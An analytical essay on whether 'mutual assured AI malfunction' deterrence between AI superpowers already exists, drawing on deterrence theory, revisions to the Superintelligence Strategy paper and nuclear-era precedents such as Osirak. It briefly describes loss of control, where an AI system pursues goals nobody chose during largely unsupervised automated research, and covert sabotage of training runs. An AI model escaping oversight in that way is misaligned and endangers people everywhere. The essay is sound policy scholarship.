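# Does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction Already Exist, or Must It Be Built?

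## What is mutual assured AI malfunction, and what does deterrence require?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states competing to build the most powerful AI. A state that seeks dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks, director of the non-profit Center for AI Safety, proposed the idea in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, they modelled the name on mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear condition in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike. They argue that the AI powers are already in such a standoff or close to it, but critics dispute this.

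Superintelligence here means AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The targets of sabotage would be frontier AI projects, which are efforts by a company or a state to build the most capable AI systems of their time.

### Why a rival might not tolerate the project

According to the summary in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, a state that builds superintelligence will either keep or lose control of it, and both outcomes endanger the state's rivals.

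In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the proposal, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) expect a state that keeps control of its AI to develop and field new weapons faster than anyone could counter them, and perhaps to undo nuclear deterrence. A promise of peaceful use would not help much. In their example, such a promise from Washington would not reassure Russia.

If a state loses control of an AI system it built, the system will act on goals that nobody chose for it, and the damage could spread beyond the state's borders. This can happen even if the state had good intentions, and its allies have as much to fear as its enemies.

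An intelligence recursion would increase both dangers. The term means fully autonomous AI research, in which many AI systems design their successors, and excludes AI-assisted research that people still direct. Hendrycks and Khoja consider a recursion the most likely route to dominance, because a state that started one slightly before its rivals might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. They also think it is a plausible way to lose control, because humans would oversee very little of the work.

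Some analysts doubt that such a gap will open. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, point out that AI advanced at a manageable pace from 2022 to 2025, with China only about six months behind the United States, and that the trailing country might steal the leader's model. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects many small advances, uneven across fields, with years between a discovery and any usable advantage. These objections weaken the fear of domination more than the fear of lost control, because a careless project could lose control of its system while barely ahead of its rivals. But a government seems unlikely to bomb a data centre over an engineering risk that its own laboratories are also taking.

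### The escalation ladder

A maiming attack is any attack, covert or open, meant to disable a rival's AI project. The proposal ranks the possible moves by severity. The least severe is espionage, which damages nothing but lets a state learn how far its rival has got and where it is weak. Next is covert sabotage, such as corrupting a training run, the long computation in which a model learns from data. Open cyberattacks are more severe, followed by physical strikes on data centres. The most severe are wider hostilities, which threaten things the rival values for reasons unrelated to AI.

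Strategists have used ladders like this since the 1960s. In *Introduction* (2021), a short history of deterrence thinking, Freedman writes that escalation at first meant the tragic idea that any serious fighting between the superpowers would grow uncontrollably into total war. The ladder presented escalation as a series of steps that governments might control, at least on the lower rungs. Freedman adds that people always found the tragic version easier to imagine.

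*Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives two uses for an escalation ladder. The rival gets a chance to back down after a mild attack, and the attacker learns whether mild attacks are enough. Hendrycks and Khoja add that when talks have failed, an early attack can itself signal to the rival that it has crossed a line. This is in some tension with the secrecy of the lower rungs, because a government won't receive that signal if its engineers blame a sabotaged training run on a software bug.

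### Denial and punishment

Freedman defines deterrence as A persuading B not to take a specified step by convincing B that it would probably lose more than it gained. Deterrence by denial works by making the step likely to fail, and deterrence by punishment works by threatening retaliation. A shopkeeper uses denial by locking the whisky in a cabinet and punishment by prosecuting every thief. A state uses denial when it keeps an army strong enough to stop an invasion at the border, and punishment when it threatens to bomb the invader's cities.

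MAD deters by threatening punishment. A missile submarine cannot stop warheads already falling on its home country, but it can destroy the attacker's cities in return. MAIM works mainly by denial, because the rival's project is disabled before it delivers anything. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and argue that, since MAIM works by preemption, it needs no retaliatory force that survives a first strike, and the victim need not know who attacked. Mazarr objects that this inverts the logic of MAD. He argues that nuclear peace rested on neither side being able to launch a successful first strike, whereas MAIM is enforced by striking first.

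Simple arithmetic shows why the distinction matters. Let G be the value a state puts on winning, C the cost of its project, and p the chance that sabotage stops the project for good. If holding back brings neither gain nor loss, racing is worthwhile whenever (1 − p)G is greater than C. Denial alone therefore deters only when p is above 1 − C/G. If the project costs a tenth of G, sabotage has to work more than nine times in ten. If the state also suffers a punishment as large as G whenever sabotage succeeds, the threshold drops to 45 per cent. The threshold rises again if the state fears that holding back would hand victory to someone else.

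The numbers are invented, but MIRI's doubt that the threat is potent enough rests on the same pattern. If sabotage only delays a project, denial is too weak to deter a state from pursuing a prize this large. The deterring state then has to move towards the top of the ladder, where denial starts to become punishment and the risk of war is greatest. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even against a state determined to race. That state would have to spend heavily on hardening its project against attack, by burying, dispersing, defending or securing it, and the expense would slow its research.

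Deterrence theorists generally trust denial more than punishment. Mazarr's earlier *Understanding Deterrence* (2018) explains that an aggressor has little reason to doubt troops already standing in its path, but can always convince itself that the defender won't carry out a threatened punishment. MAIM is meant to work by denial, but it gets less of this benefit than a garrison that can wait on the ground it defends. To deny a rival superintelligence, a state has to sabotage systems inside the rival's territory, and the rival can doubt its willingness to do so just as it would doubt a threat to punish.

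### General and immediate deterrence

General deterrence uses standing threats to keep anyone from considering a challenge. The United States practised it for decades by promising to defend Western Europe. Immediate deterrence uses threats to stop a particular challenge that is under way. The United States practised this in the crises when it feared an imminent Soviet move against Berlin.

Immediate deterrence is usually harder than general deterrence. The RAND study *What Deters and Why* (2018) explains that by then the aggressor has urgent reasons to act and has begun its preparations, so backing down has drawbacks of its own. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Lonergan (2025) suspects that AI may make general deterrence the harder of the two. She notes that great powers have largely failed to deter one another from developing and using malicious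 cyber tools in general, but have done better at deterring specific attacks. By that comparison, MAIM would be the harder kind of deterrence, because it aims to prevent the development of a technology rather than a particular use of it.

In the 1960s, the economist Thomas Schelling's *The Art of Commitment* distinguished deterrence from what he called compellence, a threat meant to make someone act. If I park my car across your road, you decide whether to collide. To make me move it, you have to drive at me, set a deadline, and convince me that you cannot stop. Schelling observed that a threat against something an opponent is already doing is partly compellence. This matters because frontier AI projects are already running. A threat tied to the start of an intelligence recursion is ordinary deterrence as long as nobody has begun one. A demand that a rival halt its present work, or open it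 to inspectors, is much closer to compellence, and raises questions about how much must stop, by when, and whether another demand will follow.

### Three situations under one name

People use the name MAIM for situations that differ a good deal.

Mutual vulnerability means that each side could damage the other's AI projects, whether or not this deters either side. It can exist even if neither side has ever thought about it.

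In a sabotage contest, rivals attack each other's projects, or expect to, but this does not restrain them. They strengthen their defences and keep building. A MIRI essay describes something similar in tabletop exercises about a superintelligence race, in which the American and Chinese sides often sabotaged each other covertly and both continued at a reduced pace. Its author had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyber warfare or even strikes halted AI development. The author acknowledges that the sample is small, and players in a game are not governments. Still, the exercises illustrate how maiming attacks could be common yet deter very little.

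A deterrence regime exists when each side changes what it tries to do because it knows about and believes the other's threats. These threats can be tacit. Freedman describes the Cold War concept of "existential deterrence", the idea that the mere presence of usable nuclear weapons made leaders cautious, whatever anyone had threatened. Mutual vulnerability can therefore become a deterrence regime without a treaty or a public declaration, but only if leaders notice it and behave differently.

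Attacks, by contrast, are poor evidence of a deterrence regime, because on the Western understanding of deterrence that Lonergan sets out, a state that has had to use force has already failed to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American preemption of Iran's nuclear programme, but that case shows only that states sabotage projects they fear.

### Six conditions

For a deterrence regime to exist between AI powers, six things have to be true.

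1. Leaders believe the stakes are that high. A government that sees a rival's AI as ordinary competition has no reason to risk a war over it. Wildeford and Delaney think this belief would have to be very confident, because the world currently treats training an AI model as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an outrage.

2. They can see rival projects. Freedman's A can fail simply by learning too late what B is up to. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) treats this as the point on which MAIM hinges. How good the view must be depends on breakout time, the time a state needs to go from a tolerated level of AI to a decisive one if it stops holding back. If breakout takes weeks and detection takes months, detection is useless.

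3. They can disable those projects for long enough. A week's interruption will not do. Nor may one success be enough: *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) raises the possibility that states use up their methods of sabotage while defences improve, until none are left.

4. They would dare to. Schelling began from the remark that nobody doubts American troops would defend California, while he had heard Frenchmen doubt that they would defend France. Having the troops was not enough to settle the second case.

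5. Both sides know all this. The relevant facts have to be common knowledge: each side knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that in such a regime there is always someone who doesn't get the word, and since private firms do most of the building, that someone could be a chief executive. Each side also has to know that restraint will keep it safe. "One more step and I shoot" deters, Schelling noted, only if the listener believes that stopping will prevent the shot.

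6. Someone holds back because of it. A government or company delays a project, opens it to inspection or never starts it, and fear of sabotage is a reason. Freedman cautions that when nothing happens, the cause may lie elsewhere, or the other side may never have intended anything.

The items on this list are standard in writing on deterrence. The emphasis on believed intentions and assurances comes from Schelling. Mazarr's *Understanding Deterrence* names three conditions for success: the aggressor's level of motivation, clarity about what the defender forbids and will do, and the aggressor's belief in the defender's capability and will. The closest precedent for this list is MIRI's seven-point checklist, which MIRI drew from this literature and applied to MAIM. The selection and order of the six items here are original, as is the inclusion of actual restraint. Restraint is a result of deterrence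 rather than a requirement for it, but it is included because the question is whether a regime exists, and the other five items could all hold while every project went ahead at full speed.

Theorists would also insist that deterrence depends on what a rival believes, so a bluff can work and a weapon that nobody suspects has no deterrent effect. Actual capability and resolve still matter for conditions three and four, because governments spend heavily on finding out whether their rivals are bluffing.

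The list has no separate entry for red lines, which are acts that a state has signalled it will answer with force or sabotage. Mazarr regards clarity as essential, and blames its absence for the failures to deter North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1990. Hendrycks and Khoja deny that deterrence needs precise lines drawn in advance. They cite the American power grid, which no rival has brought down although nobody knows exactly which cyberattack would bring a military response. The example only partly supports their case, because an attacker who blacks out a country knows that it has done something grave, just as China would know that it had invaded Taiwan, however vague Washington is about its response. AI research becomes more autonomous gradually, so a laboratory could pass the point its rivals feared without anyone there noticing. A red line can be imprecise, but both sides have to be able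 to recognise roughly where it is, so red lines fall under conditions two and five.

Mutual vulnerability requires only that each side be able to do some damage to the other's projects, which is less than the third condition requires. A sabotage contest requires leaders who care enough to attack, can find a target and are willing to hit it, even if the damage never lasts. Only a deterrence regime requires all six conditions.

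## What exactly do the authors say exists already?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define MAIM as a deterrence regime in *Superintelligence Strategy*, so by saying it exists, they claim the most demanding of these three situations. They make their strongest claim in the abstract, where they write that MAIM "already describes the strategic picture AI superpowers find themselves in". Elsewhere they make weaker claims, several of them about the future.

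| Part of the paper | Wording | What this amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | MAIM "already describes the strategic picture" | The regime exists now |
| Executive summary | "we are already approaching" a dynamic similar to MAD | The powers are on their way to it |
| Introduction | A parallel form of deterrence "could emerge" | It is possible later |
| Opening of chapter 4 | Mutual vulnerability "looms" | Even the vulnerability lies ahead |
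| Heading of section 4.1 | "MAIM Is the Default Regime" | It holds, or will hold, unless someone changes course |
| Section 4.2 | "today's default condition", but also "may arise by default" | It exists now, or may come later |
| Caption of a figure in chapter 4 | MAIM describes the current situation once it is common knowledge | It exists if both sides know that it does |
| Appendix | A dynamic that "may soon exist" | It is possible in the near future |

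Any long paper with three authors will contain some loose wording, so I wouldn't conclude much from the difference between "approaching" and "already".

But if mutual vulnerability only looms, the powers can't already be in a deterrence regime that depends on it. One way to reconcile the two statements is that today's AI projects may be easy to sabotage but not yet worth sabotaging. The vulnerability would then start to matter when a project neared superintelligence, and the abstract would be describing a situation that does not quite exist yet.

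The word "default" adds to the difficulty because it can mean either the present state of affairs, as with a factory setting, or the one that will come about if nobody intervenes. Section 4.2 contains both senses.

The figure caption sets the clearest test. If MAIM describes the present only once it is common knowledge, then the abstract is true only if American and Chinese leaders each know that their own projects are open to sabotage, and know that the other side knows it. Hendrycks left part of this open in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* (Hendrycks, 2025), his post announcing the paper on the forum LessWrong. He wrote that rival states will soon be fully aware of the threat that an American artificial superintelligence (ASI) would pose to them, "if they aren't already". Even full awareness of that threat would not meet the caption's condition, because a government can fear a rival's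 project without expecting anyone to attack its own.

### What the paper offers as evidence

In the abstract, the authors base their claim that MAIM exists on the "relative ease of sabotaging a destabilizing AI project". Ease of sabotage is good evidence of mutual vulnerability, but it doesn't show whether anyone has changed course because of it.

The authors do describe such an effect in the executive summary, where they write that "no power dares attempt an outright grab for strategic monopoly". They use "strategic monopoly" to mean an advantage that upends the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to one state's will. They distinguish it from "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue its adversaries, perhaps by wrecking their infrastructure with a cyberweapon, while those adversaries still had working nuclear deterrents.

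The claim that no power dares to make a grab for monopoly fits poorly with the paper's introduction. There the authors report that some of the world's most powerful corporations are funding several "AI Manhattan Projects" meant eventually to build superintelligence, and that investment in AI training has doubled every year for nearly a decade. If these projects count as grabs for monopoly, the prospect of sabotage has not deterred them. If they don't count, perhaps because they are private or still far from their goal, it is hard to name a state that wanted to make a grab and held back, and the lack of attempts may have nothing to do with sabotage.

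The authors also include a table of problems in managing AI risk, and its entries on deterrence seem to describe work still to be done. They class preparing cyberattacks against AI data centres as a well-defined technical task. The problems they class as open-ended include defining escalation thresholds, signalling intent, watching rival projects and adapting verification as AI changes. A government could be partway through all of these, so the table does not rule out that some of this work exists already. But a state that has yet to define its thresholds or signal its intent has given its rivals little reason to be deterred.

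### From sabotage to the threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues submitted the paper on 7 March 2025 and revised it on 14 April. Hendrycks's LessWrong announcement reproduces the March executive summary, which says that states seeking to secure their own survival "may preventively sabotage competing AI projects". The April revision changed this to "may threaten to sabotage destabilizing AI projects for deterrence" and left the sentences on either side unchanged.

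The March sentence describes states attacking each other's projects, which on its own could lead to a sabotage contest. Yet the authors concluded that no power dares make a grab for monopoly, without explaining how sabotage would produce restraint. The April wording fills this gap because it describes states making threats in order to deter, which is at least an attempt at deterrence.

It also makes the claim about the present harder to support. A threat has to be communicated to the other side, openly or by hints, and the executive summary names no government that has made one. The conclusion that "we are already approaching" a MAD-like dynamic did not change, although it now rests on threats that states "may" make.

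The change from "competing" to "destabilizing" is just as important. Any frontier AI project in a rival country competes. If all of them were targets, a laboratory could not protect itself by being cautious, and its government would gain nothing from restraint. Under the April wording, caution can keep a laboratory from becoming a target, provided that both sides roughly agree on which projects are destabilizing.

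The authors did not apply the revision consistently. In the April abstract, a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals", with no mention of a threat. In a statement promoting the paper, the Action Fund of the Center for AI Safety wrote that the bid is met with "the threat of preventive sabotage". In the Center's newsletter, rivals "would likely threaten or employ" sabotage. When Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, interviewed Hendrycks, the host introduced MAIM as a regime in which great powers "might sabotage each other's AI advances". A listener could reasonably take that as a forecast of attacks, with deterrence as a hoped-for side effect.

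### The argument that MAIM is the default

In chapter 4 the authors argue that states will end up in MAIM without having to negotiate it. The argument has five steps, which mix statements about the present with predictions.

1. States will not accept a large disadvantage in AI. (A prediction about governments.)
2. Spying on a rival's AI project and sabotaging it are relatively easy. (A claim about the present.)
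3. Defending a project against such attacks is impractical. (A claim about the present, and a prediction that this will remain true for long enough.)
4. A state that seeks a monopoly must therefore expect its rivals to disable its project. (A prediction about what the rivals will do and what the state will believe.)
5. All that remains is for states to recognise their situation. (An admission that they may not have done so yet.)

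The prediction that states won't accept a large disadvantage depends on how much an AI lead is worth. Hendrycks concedes in his announcement that a strategic monopoly would probably require undermining MAD, which he calls "a high bar". He thinks superintelligence might clear it, and the paper gives examples of how: sensors that reveal hidden submarines, AI that locates mobile missile launchers, or a missile defence good enough to stop retaliation. Until something like this looks likely, a nuclear-armed state can fall well behind in AI and still rely on its missiles. Several nuclear powers are already far behind the leaders, so it would take a larger disadvantage than the present one to provoke them.

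The claims about sabotage and defence are easier to check, because they concern data centres and laboratories that exist. Hendrycks applies them to an imagined American government project to build superintelligence. Rivals could easily find and target its data centres. Many researchers at American laboratories have family in rival nations, and many others would fail to get a security clearance. Keeping the project's secrets from a superpower would take time and money away from research, and protecting its buildings from physical attack would cost more still. These are reasonable grounds for thinking sabotage could do some damage, though critics dispute how much lasting damage it would do.

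However, defence is impractical partly by choice. Hendrycks advises laboratories to put security against terrorists and insiders ahead of security against superpowers, which he thinks is very hard to achieve and arguably much less crucial. A government that disagreed could spend far more on protection than he recommends. One LessWrong reader summarised the proposal as a plan for China and the United States to deliberately leave their AI systems open to sabotage. Both countries would have to agree to such a plan, or at least go along with it, which would not be necessary if the arrangement existed by default.

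The step from easy sabotage to expected sabotage needs more support than the authors give it. They link the ability to sabotage to the willingness to do it only by predicting that states will find a large disadvantage intolerable. "Must expect" is also ambiguous. It may mean that a sensible government ought to expect sabotage, which could be true today, but deterrence requires that the government actually expect it.

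Recognition is a bigger step than the authors make it sound, because it includes two of the six conditions for a deterrence regime: the belief that the stakes are high enough and common knowledge of the danger.

A defender of the paper could fairly answer that "strategic picture" means a situation that can exist before the players understand it. Two prisoners deciding whether to betray each other face the same payoffs whether or not they have worked them out. On this reading, the abstract could be true even if no government had noticed the situation. But payoffs that nobody has noticed do not deter anyone, and the authors call MAIM a deterrence regime in the same abstract.

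If MAIM lacks only recognition, announcing that it exists might help to create it, since officials in Washington and Beijing can read the paper too. A LessWrong commenter recommended Hendrycks's post but felt that the authors kept presenting what they wanted to happen as inevitable, in what looked like an attempt at a self-fulfilling prophecy. Whatever the authors intended, their statement that MAIM exists is poor evidence that it existed when they wrote, because people's belief in the statement might make it true.

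### The restatement of September 2025

In an essay six months later, Hendrycks and Khoja described a different default: capable nations would likely threaten preemptive sabotage against any AI project they saw as an imminent threat to their survival. They wrote that the right stabilising measures could redirect this impulse into MAIM. When sharing the essay, Khoja thought it perhaps argued for AI deterrence better than the original paper had.

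In the original paper, MAIM is the default and the stabilising measures maintain it. Hendrycks and Khoja present their essay's account as a summary of that argument, but they describe the default as an urge to sabotage, which the measures turn into MAIM. This is a different position because it makes MAIM something that states have to build. The starting point they describe lies somewhere between a sabotage contest and a deterrence regime. States make threats, but nothing ensures that the threats are clear, that rivals believe them, or that a rival who backs down will be left alone.

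The range of projects described as at risk also narrowed again, from competing projects in March 2025 to destabilizing ones in April, and by September to only those that a rival perceived as imminent threats to its own survival. The narrower version is more believable because a government is more likely to risk a war over its survival than over a competitor's progress. It also applies less to the present, unless some government already sees a rival's project as such a threat.

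### Four things "already" could mean

Critics have responded to different claims. MIRI treats MAIM as a regime that the authors propose. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* treats it as a forecast that countries will forcibly stop their rivals from racing to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney discuss what nations will be motivated to do. One LessWrong commenter was willing to suppose that mutual vulnerability to cyberattack already exists, and saw the paper as an attempt to fit AI into it. The paper gives some support to each interpretation, but each needs different evidence.

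The most modest claim is that AI projects are already vulnerable to attack by rival states. Engineers and intelligence officers could settle much of this without knowing what any leader thinks. They would need to find out how well laboratories and data centres withstand a state's hackers, saboteurs and missiles, how long repairs take, and whether China can damage American projects about as badly as the United States can damage Chinese ones.

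A stronger claim is that states have an incentive to sabotage a rival's AI project, meaning they would do better by attacking it than by letting it succeed. This depends on whether a lead in AI can become decisive and on how the victim would respond. A government may have this incentive without noticing it, so official silence does not refute the claim. Evidence that states that are behind catch up quickly, or can steal what they need, would weaken the claim.

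To show that deterrence exists, one has to find somebody who is holding back for fear of sabotage. Private warnings between governments would help explain such restraint. Much of this would be secret, so its absence from the public record is weak evidence against deterrence. Other signs are harder to hide, such as where companies put their data centres, how much they spend protecting them, and whether governments keep announcing that they intend to win.

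The remaining possibility is that deterrence will arise unaided. Nothing observed today can confirm this, and it is hard to refute without a date, because its defenders can always reply that recognition has not come yet. A series of maiming attacks after which both sides rebuilt and carried on would count heavily against it, as would evidence that earlier standoffs became stable only after years of deliberate work. Hendrycks and Khoja no longer seem to rely on this version, since their essay credits the stabilising measures with producing MAIM.

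## What does nuclear history say about how such standoffs begin?

The nuclear standoff took about a quarter of a century to form. Strategists described it before it existed, and the superpowers were already living in it by the time anyone named it. They did not put it into a treaty until 1972.

### From monopoly to treaty

The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Thinking about deterrence began almost at once, while only one country had the bomb. In *Book Review Roundtable*, introduced by Gavin, Nina Tannenwald quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who wrote in 1946 that the military had existed to win wars and must now exist chiefly to avert them.

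During its nuclear monopoly, the United States could have attacked the Soviet programme. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, but no president acted on the idea. While the Soviet Union was behind, it used spies inside the Manhattan Project to copy the American work and did not try to sabotage it. The two countries were allies at the time, so the case proves little, but it shows that a state trailing in a race may prefer theft to sabotage.

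Mutual assured destruction (MAD) began years after the first Soviet nuclear test in 1949, because it requires both sides to have nuclear forces that would survive a surprise attack. A few bombs that an enemy could destroy on the ground may invite an attack as easily as deter one. The superpowers built survivable forces in the 1960s, with missiles in submarines and underground silos. Austin Long, another contributor to the roundtable, infers that the Soviet force became survivable at some point between 1962 and 1972, which means both countries had the bomb for at least a dozen years before MAD existed.

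Those years included the worst crises of the Cold War, over Berlin and Cuba. In July 1961, sixteen years after Hiroshima, American officials were still working out the purpose of nuclear threats. That month President Kennedy read a memo in which Schelling argued that, if the United States used nuclear weapons over Berlin, it should choose targets for the message the strikes would send rather than for their military value.

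Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary from 1961 to 1968, came to believe that neither side could protect its cities. He opposed missile defences because he expected the Soviet Union to respond with more missiles. Freedman writes in his roundtable essay that Soviet leaders dismissed this reasoning at first and accepted it only around the time of the 1970s arms talks. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, both governments promised not to build a nationwide missile defence and not to interfere with the satellites each used to check on the other. The Center for American Progress's *The Choice* describes this treaty and its successors as a recognition that American security now depended partly on accommodation with a dangerous opponent. The United States left the treaty in 2002 to pursue missile defence.

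Nuclear history partly supports the idea that a standoff can exist before anyone names it. Each superpower could probably have destroyed the other some years before they signed the treaty. But that standoff depended on forces that both governments had spent enormous sums building to threaten each other. They had told each other about these forces, and had made their threats public long before the theory was settled.

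### Was MAD a fact or a policy?

*In the Shadow of MAD* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2001) traces the name "mutual assured destruction" to an opponent, Donald Brennan of the Hudson Institute, a think tank. In 1969 he put "mutual" in front of McNamara's phrase "assured destruction" to get the acronym MAD. Brennan thought it mad for two countries to hold each other's populations hostage, and he saw MAD as a policy that a government could abandon by building defences.

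The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the best-known answer in his 1989 book *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution*: "MAD is a fact, not a policy." As Charles Glaser explains in the roundtable, Jervis meant that each superpower could destroy the other's society in retaliation, doing roughly as much damage as it could by striking first. Several presidents ordered plans for small strikes on military targets, but these plans left American cities just as exposed.

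Jervis also explained how this fact could deter. Leaders who knew that a limited war might get out of hand would avoid the first steps, even if nobody believed that a leader would deliberately choose national suicide. In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons* (1988), Jervis added that the destruction could come within days or even hours, leaving little time to bargain once fighting had started.

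If Jervis was right, MAIM might also be a fact regardless of what governments say about it. But later research weakened his argument in two ways that matter for the comparison.

Long argues that MAD can weaken after it has been established. By the late 1970s the Soviet Union had more than 7,000 strategic nuclear weapons, yet a secret American review later judged its force highly vulnerable to a surprise attack. In the 1980s a senior adviser to the Soviet defence ministry calculated that the country's land-based missiles could hit only 80 targets in retaliation, while planners thought 200 were necessary. Soviet leaders built a semi-automatic launch system partly because they feared that an American strike might kill the one man able to order a response. In his reply to the roundtable, Jervis conceded that he had assumed both sides could easily keep secure forces, and that this was untrue of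 the Soviet Union.

These doubts arose even though technology strongly favoured the retaliator. Glaser points out that nuclear weapons are immensely destructive and cheap for a superpower, and that a few hundred hits at most would destroy a modern society. An attacker therefore has to destroy almost all of its rival's weapons to be safe. A state that retaliates by sabotaging AI projects is in the opposite position to a nuclear retaliator, because a single project that survives or restarts might be enough for its rival to win.

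Jervis's other difficulty was that leaders did not behave as his theory said they should. Tannenwald notes that American governments kept trying to escape mutual vulnerability through missile defence, nuclear superiority and plans for limited nuclear war. Jervis accepted much of this. He wrote that "if the revolution exists, it must be reflected in the way leaders act", and argued that their behaviour did reflect it, because both sides treated all-out war as an unimaginable disaster and avoided crises that might lead to one. In 1985 Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought".

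Even Jervis, the scholar most closely associated with the view that MAD was a fact, looked for its effects in how states behaved. The same standard seems fair for MAIM, but it is hard to meet because states can show restraint for other reasons. The political scientist John Mueller argued that nuclear weapons were "essentially irrelevant" to the long peace because the memory of two world wars would have kept the superpowers from fighting anyway. Jervis disagreed, but he accepted Mueller's observation that the United States held back from trying to liberate Eastern Europe even when it alone had the bomb. Mutual vulnerability did not yet exist, so it cannot explain that restraint.

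Neither government, then, planned or wanted the exposure of both populations, and the American government kept trying to escape it. The survivable forces, warning systems, shared understanding and treaty all took deliberate work, and the forces needed more work whenever technology changed.

### Washington and the Chinese bomb

MAIM would stop a project before it succeeds, so attacks on unfinished nuclear programmes are a closer precedent than MAD. Hendrycks and colleagues cite the American deliberations over China's programme in the early 1960s. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) reconstructs those deliberations from declassified documents.

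Mao Zedong started China's nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, during a confrontation with the United States over islands in the Taiwan Strait. The United States later placed nuclear weapons on Taiwan, which strengthened his belief that he had been right to start it. One adviser recalled that President Kennedy thought a Chinese nuclear test was likely to be the most significant and worst event of the 1960s.

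American officials knew where several of China's nuclear plants were but misunderstood what they did. Analysts assumed that China's first bomb would use plutonium, as other countries' first bombs had, and they mistook a plant at Baotou that made uranium compounds for a plutonium reactor. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964* (Burr and Richelson 2001), a collection of the documents, shows that in April 1962 the CIA did not yet know that the Lanzhou plant was meant to enrich uranium. On 15 October 1964, the day before China exploded a uranium bomb, a CIA official wrote that a test could come at any time and that the agency expected one within six to eight months.

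American officials considered options against China's nuclear programme ranging from diplomatic pressure to nuclear strikes. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, advised that open force was unrealistic. They feared retaliation and escalation, and thought an attack would go much better with Soviet help. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the programme or accept American action against it. Khrushchev showed no interest, and predicted that a nuclear China would become more restrained.

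Kennedy also discussed a commando raid with Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's leader. Kennedy asked whether aircraft could really carry 300 to 500 men so far inland without the Chinese shooting them down. In December 1963, after Kennedy's death, the Joint Chiefs finished a plan for conventional bombing. The plan required so many flights that the Chiefs proposed studying a nuclear attack on the same plants.

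Meanwhile Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, was asking whether a Chinese bomb would matter as much as Kennedy feared. He concluded that it would not, because the United States could destroy China but not the reverse. Even Chinese intercontinental missiles would not "eliminate this basic asymmetry", according to the study as quoted in The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). Johnson also warned that a raid might miss part of the programme and that China could rebuild what it lost. In September 1964 President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers opposed an unprovoked American attack. An election was weeks away, and the president wanted no war with China.

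The United States therefore had a motive, overwhelming military superiority and years of warning, and it chose to accept the Chinese bomb. Sabotage did not delay the programme, and there is little evidence that the prospect of attack deterred China. In the autumn of 1963 the columnist Stewart Alsop told American readers that the president and his inner circle had agreed in principle to stop China from becoming a nuclear power "by whatever means". China tested its bomb a year later. In August 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, Moscow threatened China's nuclear forces, but China kept its arsenal. Burr and Richelson leave open whether Moscow meant to act.

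As Hendrycks and colleagues argue, the Chinese case shows that frightened leaders consider drastic measures. It also counts against their prediction that a state seeking dominance must expect its rivals to disable its project. They could answer that superintelligence would be far more threatening than a first atomic bomb, and that Johnson's reassuring asymmetry would not apply to it. But Kennedy's government also considered the danger from China exceptional until someone studied it closely.

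### Attacks that governments carried out

Attacks on nuclear programmes are relatively rare, as Fuhrmann notes in *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs*. *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, by Fuhrmann and Kreps, covers the cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state struck another's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. Fear of retaliation or foreign condemnation did not explain why states held back. States were more likely to attack when they believed the other state might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. This is good evidence that a government will risk serious harm to stop a project it fears, though most of the targets had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate.

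In 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor, near Baghdad, before it had begun operating. Israel knew exactly where the reactor was and believed Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs, though it was poorly suited to this. Using new Iraqi sources, Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* that the raid forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult technical route, but also set off a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. Ten years later, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Saddam Hussein had increased the number of scientists and the funding at Iraq's main nuclear site tenfold, according to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*. The programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed.

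The Modern War Institute treats the Osirak raid as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which a military success leaves the attacker less secure in the long run. This may be too harsh, since Iraq still had no bomb in 1991 and nobody knows how far it would have got with an intact reactor and less urgency.

In 2007, Israel bombed a reactor in eastern Syria after obtaining photographs taken inside the building. Syria is not known to have built another reactor, and from 2011 it was fighting a civil war. This is probably the most successful of the attacks, although an opinion column, *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear* (2025), asserts that the raid delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without ending them. INSS's *The Begin Doctrine*, an Israeli analysis of such strikes, lists all-out war among the risks, especially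 between neighbours. Israel did not publicly admit to the raid until 2018, and its silence made it easier for Syria not to respond.

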